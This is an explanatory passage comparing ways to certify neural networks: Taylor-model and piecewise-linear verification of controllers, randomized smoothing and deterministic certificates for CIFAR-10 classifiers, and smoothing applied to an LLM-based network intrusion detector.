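Tools based on Taylor models can verify many tanh controllers in minutes, so a small controller can often be proved safe without changing the network. If these tools fail, retraining with ReLU or hard tanh makes the network piecewise linear, but the plant usually remains nonlinear. *OVERT* (2021) bounds the plant's dynamics with piecewise-linear functions too, so that ReLU tools can check the whole loop for a fixed number of steps. Smoothing suits controllers poorly because it certifies a choice between classes, while many controllers output a continuous command, and because its error probabilities add up over time. A 0.1% chance of error per step allows a total chance of up to 50% over the 500 steps of the CartPole problem.

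For an image classifier, the choice depends on the size of the images and which changes the guarantee must cover. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.43, so a smoothing certificate with radius 0.5 covers every such change. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 images at this radius, close to AD-CERT's 65.1%. But AD-CERT's guarantee does not depend on chance, and each prediction takes a single run. For large photographs and existing large classifiers, smoothing is more practical if there is enough computing time for many runs per prediction. If there isn't, a network like LipNeXt gives certificates without sampling, but it has to be trained for this purpose.

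For a language model, retraining with another activation would be expensive and would leave the softmax in its attention layers. Smoothing can help when the model chooses from a short list of answers and the input contains numbers to which noise can be added. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a model that detects attacks on computer networks. In its tests, the share of inputs that withstood attacks was always above the certified share, but the test was mild because the attacks targeted a different model. Free text is harder to certify because noisy runs can produce many different answers, without a majority for any one.
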